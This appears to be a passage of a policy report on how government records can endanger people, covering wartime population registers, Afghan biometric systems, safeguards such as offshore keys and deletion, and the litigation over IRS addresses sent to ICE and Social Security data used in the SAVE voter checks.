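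Registers alone can't explain why a larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium, because Belgium had kept population registers for longer and also made Jews register. Within Belgium, 65 per cent of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37 per cent in Brussels. Antwerp hired forty extra clerks and updated its Jewish register daily, but its police were also more willing to make arrests, so the effects of the register and the police are hard to separate. Registered addresses probably did the most damage where police were ready to use them, as they were in Amsterdam.

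### The systems left behind in Afghanistan

The Afghan records were newer and more detailed, and foreign governments had paid for many of them. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, describes six systems. Its evidence on whether the Taliban could use them varies considerably from system to system.

| System | Who ran it | What it held | Evidence of Taliban access |
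|---|---|---|---|
| e-Tazkira, the national identity card | Communications ministry, with a contractor | Relatives' names, ethnicity, tribe, religion, profession, fingerprints, iris scans | Unconfirmed |
| ABIS, a US military database | US Defense Department, with the company Leidos | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including detainees and people who worked for US projects | Reported capture of some handheld devices |
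| AABIS, its Afghan counterpart | Afghan government, with FBI support | Biometrics of soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown |
| APPS, army and police payroll | Interior and defence ministries, with the Afghan company Netlinks | Addresses, relatives, ethnicity, religion, two character witnesses, biometrics | Conflicting accounts |
| Intelligence agency payroll | National Directorate of Security | Similar details about its staff | A former official's claim, unverified |
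| Supreme Court payroll | Supreme Court | Judges' addresses, families, biometrics and car number plates | Judges' suspicions, unconfirmed |

The ministries needed the payroll systems to know whom they were paying, but for the Taliban the same records were also a list of former enemies, with their relatives' addresses.

The Taliban tried to identify people biometrically. A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. They told him they would kill him if the scan confirmed that he was a soldier. The scan produced no match and they let him go, which suggests that the scanner was not connected to a complete army database. He also described checkpoints where fighters compared people with lists of names and photographs.

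Some judges had stronger reasons to think that the Taliban had their payroll data. One said that fighters looking for her went to her mother's home, and that only the Supreme Court system had that address. Others relayed a report that fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a judge at a passport office. Neither account establishes which database the Taliban used, if any. A Taliban commander told a news outlet in August 2021 that his unit was already accessing national biometric systems, but he may have been boasting.

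Human Rights Watch documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule. Neighbours and former colleagues could have identified them without a computer. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* concluded that it was far from clear whether the Taliban had the data.

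Many Afghans had expected something like this. Five of the judges had hidden their profession when they applied for identity cards, and a former deputy commander of the armed forces had registered as a farmer. The identity system also limited each regional office to records of people from its own region, but authorised staff in Kabul could look up anyone, so whoever took over the ministry gained that access too.

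### Encryption keys held abroad

Encryption scrambles records so that nobody can read them without a key, which is a long secret number. It offers little protection against a new regime that finds the key in the same building as the records. An office could instead keep its records in its own country and leave the key with an organisation abroad, which would unlock individual files on request.

Seltzer and Anderson describe a similar arrangement in a sensitive survey. The researchers kept the answers in one file and the names in another, and stored a third file, which linked the two, in a foreign country, out of reach of domestic courts. This would be harder for a benefits office because it uses its records all day, while survey researchers rarely need the linking file.

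Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency open 2,000 household files a day, and the foreign key-holder will unlock at most 3,000 a day. A new director who wanted all 400,000 files would need more than four months to get them, and the key-holder would probably notice within days. A payroll office can't work under such a limit because it needs everyone's name and bank details at once on payday, and for an army, that list is already the dangerous part of the data.

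The office has to prepare all this well in advance. It must encrypt its backups, its exports and any copies on laptops. If the benefits assistant keeps readable summaries of the files in a search index, the new director can search the index. The agreement with the key-holder must also define what counts as a takeover.

In a government's last days, only the key-holder needs to act, by refusing further requests. Nobody in the captured office can give it orders, though it may hesitate if two rival governments both claim to be in charge. The keys could instead expire unless named officials renewed them each week, but a new regime could threaten those officials. A judge told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had ordered his court administrator to hand over a password for the criminal case system.

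The everyday drawback is that benefit payments would depend on a foreign organisation and a working connection to it. A severed cable could stop payments, and the key-holder's own government could block them to put pressure on the country. Splitting the key among several holders would reduce the risk of a deliberate block.

### Remote revocation

Remote revocation means cancelling accounts or disabling devices from another location. It works best when the whole system runs abroad. If the servers are in the ministry, a technician can remove the disks and, unless the ministry has encrypted them, read them without logging in.

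Access to the army and police payroll may have been successfully revoked. In March 2022 a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. He said he heard this from technology officers in both ministries and from a senior employee of Netlinks, who believed the US government had blocked access and taken the servers out of the country. Another former official said the Taliban did have access. Neither the US government nor Netlinks gave a substantive answer.

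If the adviser was right, the safeguard depended on someone in Washington deciding to act while the Afghan government still existed. Acting then would have left the two ministries without their personnel and pay records while they were still fighting a war. If a benefits office acted too early, families would miss their rent, so officials would be tempted to wait until they were certain, and by then the new regime might already control the servers.

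Revoking access also doesn't work on a device that is offline. US forces carried handheld scanners that could each store at least several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for. The newer model stored less, but it still held the profiles of local people who worked on US projects. Engineers could make a scanner erase its records after a set period without a connection, such as three days, but a patrol that was offline for that long in a remote valley would lose the records it needed.

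Anyone who can restore access also needs to be out of the new regime's reach. According to a person involved with one of the Afghan systems, the Taliban detained two senior employees to force their company to keep maintaining it, but the company refused. The company would have been in a safer position if no one in Afghanistan had been technically able to help, although the Taliban might not have believed that.

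### Deletion before handover

An office that has encrypted every copy of its records can delete them quickly by destroying the only key, which makes all the copies unreadable, including backups that nobody has time to collect. Otherwise, staff have to find each copy, and organisations tend to make more copies than they remember. In 1946 the Dutch authorities ordered municipalities to send in population cards marked "J" for destruction, but many municipalities had kept duplicates of their wartime lists of Jewish residents. Croes and Tammes later used these duplicates to calculate survival rates for 306 places.

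Someone also has to order the data secured or erased in time. Biometric Update's *Urgent call to erase biometric, digital ID databases in Afghanistan* reported that civil society groups wanted this done. But the groups wrote in their letter, which Access Now published, that the Taliban were already taking over key cities and government functions. A former official said that equipment at the intelligence agency "was left behind in the rush to exit".

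Two wartime cases in Tammes show that a missing list of Jews can delay an occupier. In Denmark the board of the Jewish community moved its papers to public archives on 8 September 1943, and German soldiers who raided its offices nine days later found very little. The plan to arrest the country's 8,000 Jews then leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 of them to Sweden by boat. In Athens the Italians destroyed their lists of names as they withdrew, and the rabbi and community leaders refused to make new ones. The German commander ordered Jews to register at the synagogue instead, and deportations followed in March 1944. Besides the delay, Danish Jews had a warning and a neutral country across the water.

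A new regime could rebuild a benefits database much as the Germans did in Athens. It would only have to announce that payments had stopped until everyone registered again, and the poorest families would find it hardest to stay away.

A payroll office that deletes its records loses its proof of who is owed wages and pensions, and a benefits office loses the evidence for its decisions. An encrypted copy abroad would let a later government restore the records, but that copy would also need protection. If officials used the same emergency procedure after an ordinary election, they would be destroying public records to obstruct their lawful successors.

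Holding less data is safer. After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register, as Seltzer and Anderson note. A benefits office can't stop asking about immigration status while eligibility depends on it, but it could delete the immigration papers once it had decided a claim. Families would then have to submit them again at every renewal, and auditors would find it much harder to check whether the original decision was right.

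## How tax addresses reached immigration enforcement

A tax agency needs addresses to send bills and refunds, so it can't delete them to protect people. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, has addresses for many people without legal status because they too owe tax on their income. Congress made this information confidential in 1976. In August 2025 the IRS sent 47,289 addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security that arrests and deports people. Congress had lifted the confidentiality rule for the census during wartime, but it did not lift the tax rule before this transfer. The IRS processed ICE's request with a program that skipped several of the law's conditions for sharing addresses.

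### What section 6103 allows

Before 1976, the executive branch decided who could see tax records. The IRS gave other agencies about 80 million transcripts a year, and one senator called it a "lending library", according to a court brief for 85 members of Congress from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026). The Watergate scandal then exposed efforts by President Nixon's White House to harass people on its "enemies list". Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which rewrote section 6103 of the tax code.

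Section 6103 makes tax returns and "return information" confidential unless a listed exception applies. Return information covers nearly everything the IRS knows about a taxpayer, including the mailing address. The rule binds any federal employee who obtains the information, so it still applies after the data reach another agency.

Several exceptions allow disclosure for crimes unrelated to tax. Investigators normally need a court order under section 6103(i)(1) to get information that a taxpayer put on a return, and the judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime. Section 6103(i)(5) lets a court release information to find a fugitive only if there is a federal arrest warrant for a felony.

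Section 6103(i)(2) requires no judge. It covers information that the IRS got from somewhere other than the taxpayer, such as financial papers that police seized in a raid. The head of the agency that wants it, or one of a few other senior officials, must ask in writing and give:

- the taxpayer's name and address
- the tax period concerned
- the legal authority for the criminal investigation or proceeding
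- the specific reason why the information is or may be relevant

The IRS may then give the information only to officers and employees "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal case, and they may use it only for that case. Their agency must store it securely, restrict access to it, and return it or make it impossible to disclose when they finish.

Section 6103(i)(2) lets the IRS give investigators some information without a court order, but not information that came from the taxpayer. Congress later added a sentence under which a taxpayer's identity, including the mailing address, does not count as information from the taxpayer for the purposes of that exception. For years the IRS took this to mean that it could include an address when it sent an investigator other information, to identify whose file it was. Judge Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, quotes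 the agency's manual: "Requests for addresses only are invalid." In 1999 the IRS wanted Congress to change the law before the agency would give information to the immigration service.

### How the agreement came about

On 18 February 2025, ICE asked the IRS to help it find about 700,000 people with final removal (deportation) orders. The request covered Social Security numbers, relatives and internet addresses, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). IRS officials refused because the request did not meet the legal requirements.

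The Treasury Secretary, who oversees the IRS, and the Homeland Security Secretary signed an agreement on 7 April. Hussein (2026) reported in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times.’* that the acting IRS commissioner resigned over the agreement. Ten days later the IRS removed from its manual the rule against address-only requests.

On paper, the agreement kept the conditions of section 6103(i)(2). ICE would give each person's name and address, the tax period, the criminal law involved, the reason for the request and the names of the officers working on the case. It would also give the date of the removal order. The IRS would review each request and return any that did not meet the requirements.

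At first, IRS staff sent back ICE's requests for addresses. Judge Talwani (2026) traces these requests through the agencies' records in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*. On 5 June ICE asked for the latest addresses of its "full alien population", 7,615,279 people. An ICE official said that the main goal was to "enrich the data" and that ICE might not have an address for everyone. The IRS rejected the request two days later. On 24 June ICE asked about some 7.3 million people, and IRS staff found that the request lacked four things, including a specific reason and the identities of the officers working on the cases.

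ICE tried again on 27 June with a list of about 1.28 million people. The official in charge of the legal review told IRS staff not to send anything until he approved. A Treasury official then phoned one of the staff and asked him to get approval from someone else, who gave it the same day.

The refusals delayed the first transfer by more than five months and cut ICE's request from over seven million people to 1.28 million. They ended when Treasury officials found someone who would agree. The plaintiffs in the Washington case say the IRS also excluded senior leaders who opposed its new approach to data, including its chief privacy officer and about 50 technology executives. The IRS denies having such a general policy.

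### What the program checked

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes the main matching method, drawing on a sworn declaration by Dottie Romo, the chief risk and control officer of the IRS. ICE's file had fields for each person's name, taxpayer number and address. The taxpayer number is a Social Security number or, for people who can't get one, a number that the IRS issues for tax purposes. The exchange worked like this:

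1. The IRS screened out people who had not stayed more than 90 days after their final removal order, because they could not have committed the crime ICE cited.
2. The program looked in the address field for a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code, the American postal code.
3. It compared the first name, last name and taxpayer number with IRS records.
4. If they matched, the IRS disclosed the person's last known address without comparing it with the address from ICE.

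Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the number in the address field did not have to be a real ZIP code. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street. Others contained placeholders or the addresses of detention facilities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Implementation Questioned by Appeals Court* (2026).

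The IRS returned 47,289 addresses on 7 August 2025, covering 3.7 per cent of the 1.28 million people on the list. The number match produced 42,695 of the addresses, or 90.3 per cent, and a second matching method produced the other 4,594.

Rosa Lima, a hypothetical woman, has an old removal order and files a tax return every spring. Her record could pass the program without meeting the statute's requirements.

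| Item | ICE's entry | Program | Section 6103(i)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Rosa Lima | Matches, passes | Met |
| Taxpayer number | Her correct number | Matches, passes | Not required |
| Address | "Unknown Address", 00000 | Five digits, passes | Not met, no address |
| Investigator | The official named for everyone on the list | Not checked | Not met, nobody is working on her case |
| Reason | One general reason for the whole list | Not checked | Not met, no specific reason |

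The program would return the address from Lima's latest tax return. It would probably have found the right person, because a name and a taxpayer number identify someone much better than an old address does. The address requirement also limits whom an agency can ask about, although a programmer could easily think the field unnecessary. If ICE has no address for Lima, it can't use this exception to find her and would need a court order.

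Romo estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the 47,289 people, or at most 2,364, had incomplete or insufficient addresses in ICE's file. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who heard the Washington case, put the number of violations at about 42,695. She counted every number match because the IRS had not first determined whether ICE's request included the taxpayer's address. Romo's figure is a better guide to how many people had cases like Lima's, and the judge's figure is a better guide to how often the IRS skipped this check.

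### The government's reading of the law

The government has a good argument that section 6103(i)(2) can cover addresses alone, because the sentence Congress added about a taxpayer's identity does not require an agency to ask for anything else. Community groups sued over the planned sharing in March 2025, before the IRS had sent anything. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused them an injunction. Judge Edwards, writing for the panel, called the text "crystal clear".

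The groups objected that ICE must already have an address to make a valid request, so asking only for an address would be absurd. Edwards replied that an agency may want to update or confirm the address it has. The groups also relied on a 1982 report by the congressional committee that settled the final bill. The committee intended identity details to keep their protection unless an agency also asked for something else. Edwards acknowledged this intent but held that it could not override the statute's text, and noted that a Senate committee had taken the opposite view a year earlier.

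If the panel was right, a rule in the old IRS manual had protected immigrants for years, though the statute did not require it. The rule worked while the leadership wanted it, but the IRS could drop it without anyone else's approval.

The government's reading of "personally and directly engaged" is weaker. Its lawyers said that an officer could be engaged in this way in an investigation "that starts with a high-level view of agency data". This has some merit because wilfully staying for more than 90 days after a final removal order can be a crime, so a list of people who have done so is a list of possible suspects. But ICE named the same official, an assistant director, for everyone on the list, and spending five minutes on each case would take him more than fifty years of full-time work.

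Talwani held that overseeing or managing other people's investigations was not enough. She also doubted that ICE was running specific criminal investigations. Its officers first gather evidence about someone, including every known address, and then decide whether to seek a prosecution or arrest and deport the person. She could not see how an officer could use a tax address for a prosecution and ignore it for a deportation.

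### How the rulings fit together

The courts have issued four main decisions, all at a preliminary stage, so none is a final judgment.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | District court, Washington | The IRS may send ICE data under this exception only in strict compliance with it |
| 5 February 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | ICE and Homeland Security may not use the data they received |
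| 24 February 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The agreement itself is probably lawful |
| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The exchange procedure is probably unlawful, and the November injunction stands |

The two appeal decisions are compatible. The community groups had challenged the text of the agreement, which required ICE to supply an address. Edwards warned that "not any random address will suffice" and declined to rule on what the agencies had done after signing. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit that helps people on low incomes with their taxes, joined a business association and two unions in challenging what the IRS did. Judge Patricia Millett sat on both panels.

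In the November decision, Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken several conditions of the exception, including those on the address, the specific reason and the tax period. She also found that it had abandoned its old policy without explaining why or considering the people who had relied on it. On appeal, the government called the flawed disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. The government said its only practice was to comply with valid requests.

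The appeals court rejected this explanation in September. The program accepted a record with no address because it was applying the test the IRS had chosen, so it would make the same mistake every time. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "systematically will cause IRS to continue to ignore" the legal requirement, as Law & Crime reported. When the government complained that the injunction impeded criminal investigations, Pillard called that "a gripe with Congress, not the court."

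Congress could change section 6103, but it has rejected proposals to let immigration officials use tax information, according to the Caucus brief.

The Massachusetts decision is harder to fit with the others. Talwani suspended the agreement itself, treating it as a final decision that courts could review. Nineteen days later, the D.C. Circuit held that the agreement was only a nonbinding statement of policy. The government has appealed Talwani's order to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. It argued in June that the order was hindering criminal law enforcement (Sikes, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*, 2026). In August it added that the community organisations had no right to sue because their injuries were speculative (Thomson Reuters, *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, 2026).

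The First Circuit heard the case on 7 October. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. It does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. It could also reinstate the agreement and still stop ICE from using the addresses it received in August 2025.

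### Who writes the test

The agreement became public in April 2025, when the government disclosed it in court. The test in the address field became public only with Romo's declaration of 11 February 2026, six months after the IRS had used it. In October 2025, a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the IRS would not respond to a request without the taxpayer's name and address, but the IRS had already responded to such requests. The lawyer may not have known this, since the agreement did not show what the program accepted.

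An outside auditor with access to the program could have found the problem quickly by submitting a few test records like Lima's. The IRS could also have written a better test that compared ICE's address with those in its own records, as Kollar-Kotelly thought it should. It could have counted how often the same investigator appeared and stopped the request long before the count reached a million.

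Other conditions are harder to put into code. A program can check that a reason was entered, but this one could not verify that the reason was specific or true. A language model like the invented benefits assistant could detect that the reasons were all the same. But officials would still write its instructions and decide what to do with the requests it flagged, and ICE could also use a language model to write 1.28 million different reasons.

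The main weakness was that the IRS had to enforce the law against its own superiors at the Treasury, who wanted the addresses sent. The IRS both wrote the program and interpreted the conditions. Neither ICE nor the Treasury had reason to complain that the test was too easy, and the taxpayers did not know about the test. If each disclosure had required a court order, a judge outside both agencies would have looked at the evidence. Congress imposed that requirement for fugitives but not under section 6103(i)(2).

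The November injunction partly fills this gap by requiring the IRS to give the court advance notice of new disclosures. The government objected to a "pre-clearance regime". According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026), the appeals court called the government's complaint that the injunction was unusual and harmful "weak sauce", because the IRS can file the notices under seal. The judges considered advance notice important because unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy".

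### The addresses ICE already has

The November injunction came fifteen weeks after the IRS had sent the addresses. ICE was not a party to that case, so Kollar-Kotelly could not order it to stop using them. She ordered the Treasury to tell Homeland Security that ICE must restrict access to the data and, after use, return it or make it undisclosable. Eleven weeks later, in a case that did include ICE, Talwani ordered it not to view, copy or use the addresses.

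By then ICE had already used the addresses. According to an official's declaration, a technology division compared them with its list and identified about 33,000 "updated addresses". It gave a second team access to the data on the day the data arrived. The official later said the data were on the government computer of an unnamed "lead architect", and that nobody else had access. It is unclear whether the second team had kept a copy. Talwani held that the comparison was itself illegal, because the people who made it were not working on a criminal case. She ordered ICE to give the architect a copy of her order.

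An order like this can keep the addresses out of ICE's main databases and expose anyone who uses them to punishment for contempt of court. The list also becomes less useful each year the order remains in force, because people move. The September ruling may deter further transfers as well. The judges warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over" and that officials who wilfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties, so it would be much harder to call another bulk transfer a mistake.

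It would be hard to prove that ICE had broken the order. On Talwani's reading of the declaration, about 70 per cent of the addresses were new to ICE, so it already had some 14,000. An officer who visits one of those homes can truthfully say that the address was in ICE's own files, even if the tax data had confirmed it. Without a reliable record of who had opened the tax data, a court would have little evidence of a breach.

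An injunction also cannot easily restore people's confidence in the tax system. Members of the organisations that sued in Massachusetts said they were afraid to file returns, including some who had work permits and whose deportation the government had deferred. People who stop filing lose tax credits and may damage their chances of getting legal status. The IRS had assured people without Social Security numbers since 1995, when it proposed taxpayer numbers for them, that the numbers were for tax use only.

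Talwani did not order ICE to delete the addresses. If the First Circuit lifts her order, ICE will still have them, and the November injunction, which binds the IRS, won't stop ICE from using them.

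## Social Security records in a citizenship database

The IRS sent addresses to ICE in a single transfer, so a court could establish when it happened and how many addresses it included. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, instead gave Homeland Security an ongoing connection to its records. From May 2025, state officials could upload a list of voters to a Homeland Security service called SAVE, which checked each person against Social Security records and reported whether it could confirm their citizenship. SAVE had started as a tool for benefits offices, and Congress passed no new law to change it.

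### One applicant at a time

Congress ordered the creation of SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 so that states could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. The same law required the system to protect applicants' privacy "to the maximum degree possible", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

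A caseworker entered one applicant's details, usually with a number from the immigration authorities, such as the one on a green card. SAVE searched Homeland Security's records and a few immigration files at the State and Justice Departments. It returned the applicant's status, and the caseworker decided the claim.

SAVE completed 24.7 million checks in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026). States had also used it since 2005 to check the citizenship of some registered voters, so that purpose was not new. But a state could not check its whole electoral roll this way, for three practical reasons that had little to do with privacy law.

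### Three limits that disappeared

Until 2025, SAVE held almost no records on people born in the United States unless they had dealt with the immigration authorities, for example by sponsoring a relative. A search for a typical voter would have found no record. Homeland Security added citizens by birth that year, which extended SAVE to nearly everyone with a Social Security number.

SAVE searches had also required an immigration number, which benefits offices could ask applicants for but election offices rarely had. Homeland Security removed this obstacle by connecting SAVE to SSA's master files, which hold names, Social Security numbers, dates and places of birth, citizenship codes and records of deaths. An official can now search with a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number.

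Homeland Security learns more from such a search than the state does. If the state supplies four digits of a Social Security number and SSA finds a match, SSA sends Homeland Security the full nine-digit number for the department's own records, as the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains. SSA also sends the person's citizenship code, state or country of birth and, if it has one, immigration number. The state gets back the details it submitted and a short result such as "U.S. Citizen", "Deceased" or a request for more information.

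Finally, Homeland Security allowed officials to search in bulk by uploading a spreadsheet. Previously, they had to check people individually. If a single query takes three minutes, checking a million voters that way would take 50,000 hours.

| | A million single queries | One bulk upload |
|---|---|---|
| Details needed for each person | An immigration number | Name, date of birth, four digits |
| Entering the data | 50,000 hours of typing | Copying columns from the electoral roll |
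| Staff | 25 people for a year | One person, perhaps for a day |
| Waiting for results | Spread over the year | Seconds to days |

Staff must still follow up on the people whom SAVE cannot confirm as citizens, but the first pass takes almost no work. An election office making single queries would check people it had some reason to doubt, but a bulk upload lets it check everybody, so people whose citizenship nobody had questioned can also come under suspicion.

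None of the three changes would have been enough without the others. Bulk upload would have been of little use to an election office that had no immigration numbers. Without bulk upload, the office would still have had to spend 50,000 hours typing, even with the link to SSA.

### An agreement in May, notices in the autumn

On 25 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on elections. The order directed Homeland Security to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and directed SSA to open its databases for the same purpose. The two agencies signed a letter agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later.

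Homeland Security had published at least eight notices about SAVE since 2001, so its staff knew the Privacy Act's 30-day notice procedure. But it published no notice before the launch. Internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025 described the changes as "not in compliance" with the Act, but the searches continued.

The League of Women Voters, a voting rights organisation, and EPIC sued in September. At a hearing that autumn, the government's lawyers would not say whether the Act applied to the changes. Homeland Security then published a notice on 31 October, more than five months after the launch, and SSA published its own on 12 November. Homeland Security's new routine use was to take effect on 1 December, the last day for comments. The duty to publish therefore did not delay the new SAVE, whereas the notice about TANF records came with a seven-week wait.

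The notices also placed only loose limits on what could happen to the data next. Homeland Security's notice allows it to pass SAVE records to SSA and to "other authorized entities" to help determine someone's citizenship or immigration status, provided it has approved an agreement with them. SSA's notice allows it to give Homeland Security citizenship and immigration information under section 1373(a) of the immigration code, a 1996 provision. Neither permission is limited to voter checks. Section 1373 also forbids anyone to restrict government bodies from keeping information about immigration status or exchanging it with each other. An immigration officer would therefore have a plausible legal argument for using the search results.

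### Citizens whom SAVE could not confirm

SSA records citizenship to decide who may work and who qualifies for its benefits. People who become citizens do not have to tell the agency until they ask for a new card or claim a benefit. SSA considers the information accurate for its own programmes but warns that it may be out of date for other uses.

Elena Cruz, a hypothetical voter, got her Social Security number as a foreign student in 2009 and became a citizen in 2018, but her file still has the code for a foreign student. When her county uploads its voter roll, SSA returns the old code to Homeland Security. If her file includes an immigration number, SAVE searches other federal databases, an employee reviews the results, and the county may learn that she is a citizen. If it doesn't, the search stops and the county gets a message asking for her immigration number, which it doesn't have. The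 county then has to write to Cruz for proof of citizenship. If she lives in Texas and doesn't answer within 30 days, she can lose her voter registration.

Four naturalised citizens in Texas said in sworn statements to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that this had happened to them. Two kept their registrations by sending proof of citizenship. Texas cancelled the other two registrations and had not restored them when the voters signed their statements. Texas had also announced that it would refer people to the state's attorney general for investigation if they had voted and SAVE identified them as noncitizens.

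In Travis County, Texas, an independent investigation found that 25 per cent of the supposed noncitizens had already proved their citizenship, a figure Texas did not dispute. This is probably a minimum, because it leaves out citizens whose proof was not already on file. A later examination of the programme found a similar figure, 22 per cent, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026).

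Both percentages describe the people SAVE flagged, who are a small share of the voters it checked. If a state searched for a million voters, SAVE flagged 400, and a quarter of those were citizens, that would be 100 people. The government and Texas stressed how few voters have outdated records, and Texas added that it never removes anyone based on a SAVE response alone. The government also argued, in its *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026), that a search by Social Security number produces only three kinds of answer: the person is a citizen, is dead, or needs further checking. That describes the software fairly, but the agreement that states sign requires them to demand proof from everyone SAVE does not confirm, so a voter whose SSA file has a gap has to provide it.

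### The judgment of June 2026

In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the new system because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. She ruled for the plaintiffs on 22 June 2026, after states had run their rolls through the system, and set aside the system and the two notices.

Her first ground was the Social Security Act, which makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if officials obtain or maintain them under a law enacted since 1 October 1990. The government had not denied that SAVE disclosed such records, so she treated the point as conceded. She also found the agencies had broken the Privacy Act by giving no advance notice and by using the data for an incompatible purpose. People had supplied it to get a Social Security number, and she saw no connection between that and checking electoral rolls. Her last ground was that the agencies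 had not considered people like Cruz, who had no reason to think an old entry at SSA could affect their vote.

The government's main defence was section 1373. Under section 1373(a), no government body or official may prohibit or restrict anyone in government from sending Homeland Security information about a person's citizenship or immigration status, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Section 1373(c) requires Homeland Security to answer when a state asks about somebody's status.

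Sooknanan read section 1373(a) as a ban on obstruction that gives no agency a new power to disclose. The Justice Department had taken much the same view in a 1999 opinion about census records. She also pointed to another part of the 1996 law, which set up a trial system for checking whether employees may work. Under that system, Congress let SSA confirm or not confirm a worker's details but forbade it to release anything more. Those limits would make little sense if section 1373 already allowed SSA to send Homeland Security any information it chose.

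### The two stay decisions

The government appealed and asked for a stay, an order suspending the judgment during the appeal. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one, largely because the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after it lost, and had then taken them straight to the appeals court. Sooknanan had invited it to file a motion asking her to consider them first.

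One of the government's late arguments may still matter. *Defendants reply in support of motion for stay pending appeal* (2026) points out that SSA has kept Social Security number records since 1936, under a 1935 law, so a rule about laws enacted since 1990 might not cover them. The appeals court saw no strong sign that the late arguments would succeed, but it was deciding quickly, and no court had yet examined them in full. Judge Gregory Katsas would have granted the stay. *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders* (Smith, 2026) reports his argument that SAVE was returning information about people the states had already identified, and was not giving the states Social Security numbers.

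On 25 September the Supreme Court granted the stay by six votes to three. In its unsigned opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Court accepted that the plaintiffs could probably sue, because a naturalised voter in Louisiana with an outdated SSA file would have had to prove her citizenship. But it found that their claims would probably fail.

The majority reasoned that Congress could not forbid interference with sending this information to Homeland Security without also authorising the department to receive it. Otherwise an SSA official would break the privacy laws by sending it and section 1373 by withholding it. The majority thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that conflict, and concluded that section 1373 "likely supersedes" the other restrictions. The majority also found that the judgment harmed the government by keeping it from using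 its preferred system to answer states.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. She argued that section 1373 stops officials and agencies from imposing restrictions, but that here the restriction came from statutes Congress had passed. The majority called this distinction illusory, reasoning that a law restricts disclosure only when someone invokes it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules* that Jackson also thought disenfranchising even a few lawful voters was worse than any harm to the government.

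Jackson's reading seems to fit the wording better, because section 1373 is addressed to people and bodies that might interfere. But Congress normally uses the word "notwithstanding" to override other laws, which supports the majority's reading. If Congress meant to override only state rules and internal agency policies, its reference to federal law was oddly broad.

In granting the stay, the majority predicted the outcome of a full appeal but did not decide it, so the D.C. Circuit can still uphold Sooknanan's judgment. Even so, a lower court will find it hard to ignore a reading of the statute that six justices have said is likely correct.

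If that reading prevails, it will affect more than SSA. Section 1373 also overrides state and local law, so a state confidentiality rule might not stop the director in the benefits example from telling Homeland Security which applicants lack legal status. However, an address is not obviously information about status, and the section does not force an unwilling director to send anything. A federal government that wanted citizenship answers from the census could also cite the decision to argue that Section 1373 overrides Title 13's confidentiality rules. In 1942 officials had to persuade Congress to lift census confidentiality, whereas for SAVE, government lawyers relied on a clause that had been in force for 29 years when the new system launched.

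### Since the stay

The Supreme Court's order came 39 days before the midterm elections. Federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters in the last 90 days before a federal election, so election experts expected the order to have a limited immediate effect, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). That limit may not last, because the Supreme Court was due to decide in early December whether states may purge suspected noncitizens shortly before an election, according to News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026).

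The stay lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court has dealt with any request to review that decision. The D.C. Circuit had expedited the appeal, and by late November the Supreme Court's docket showed no further entries.

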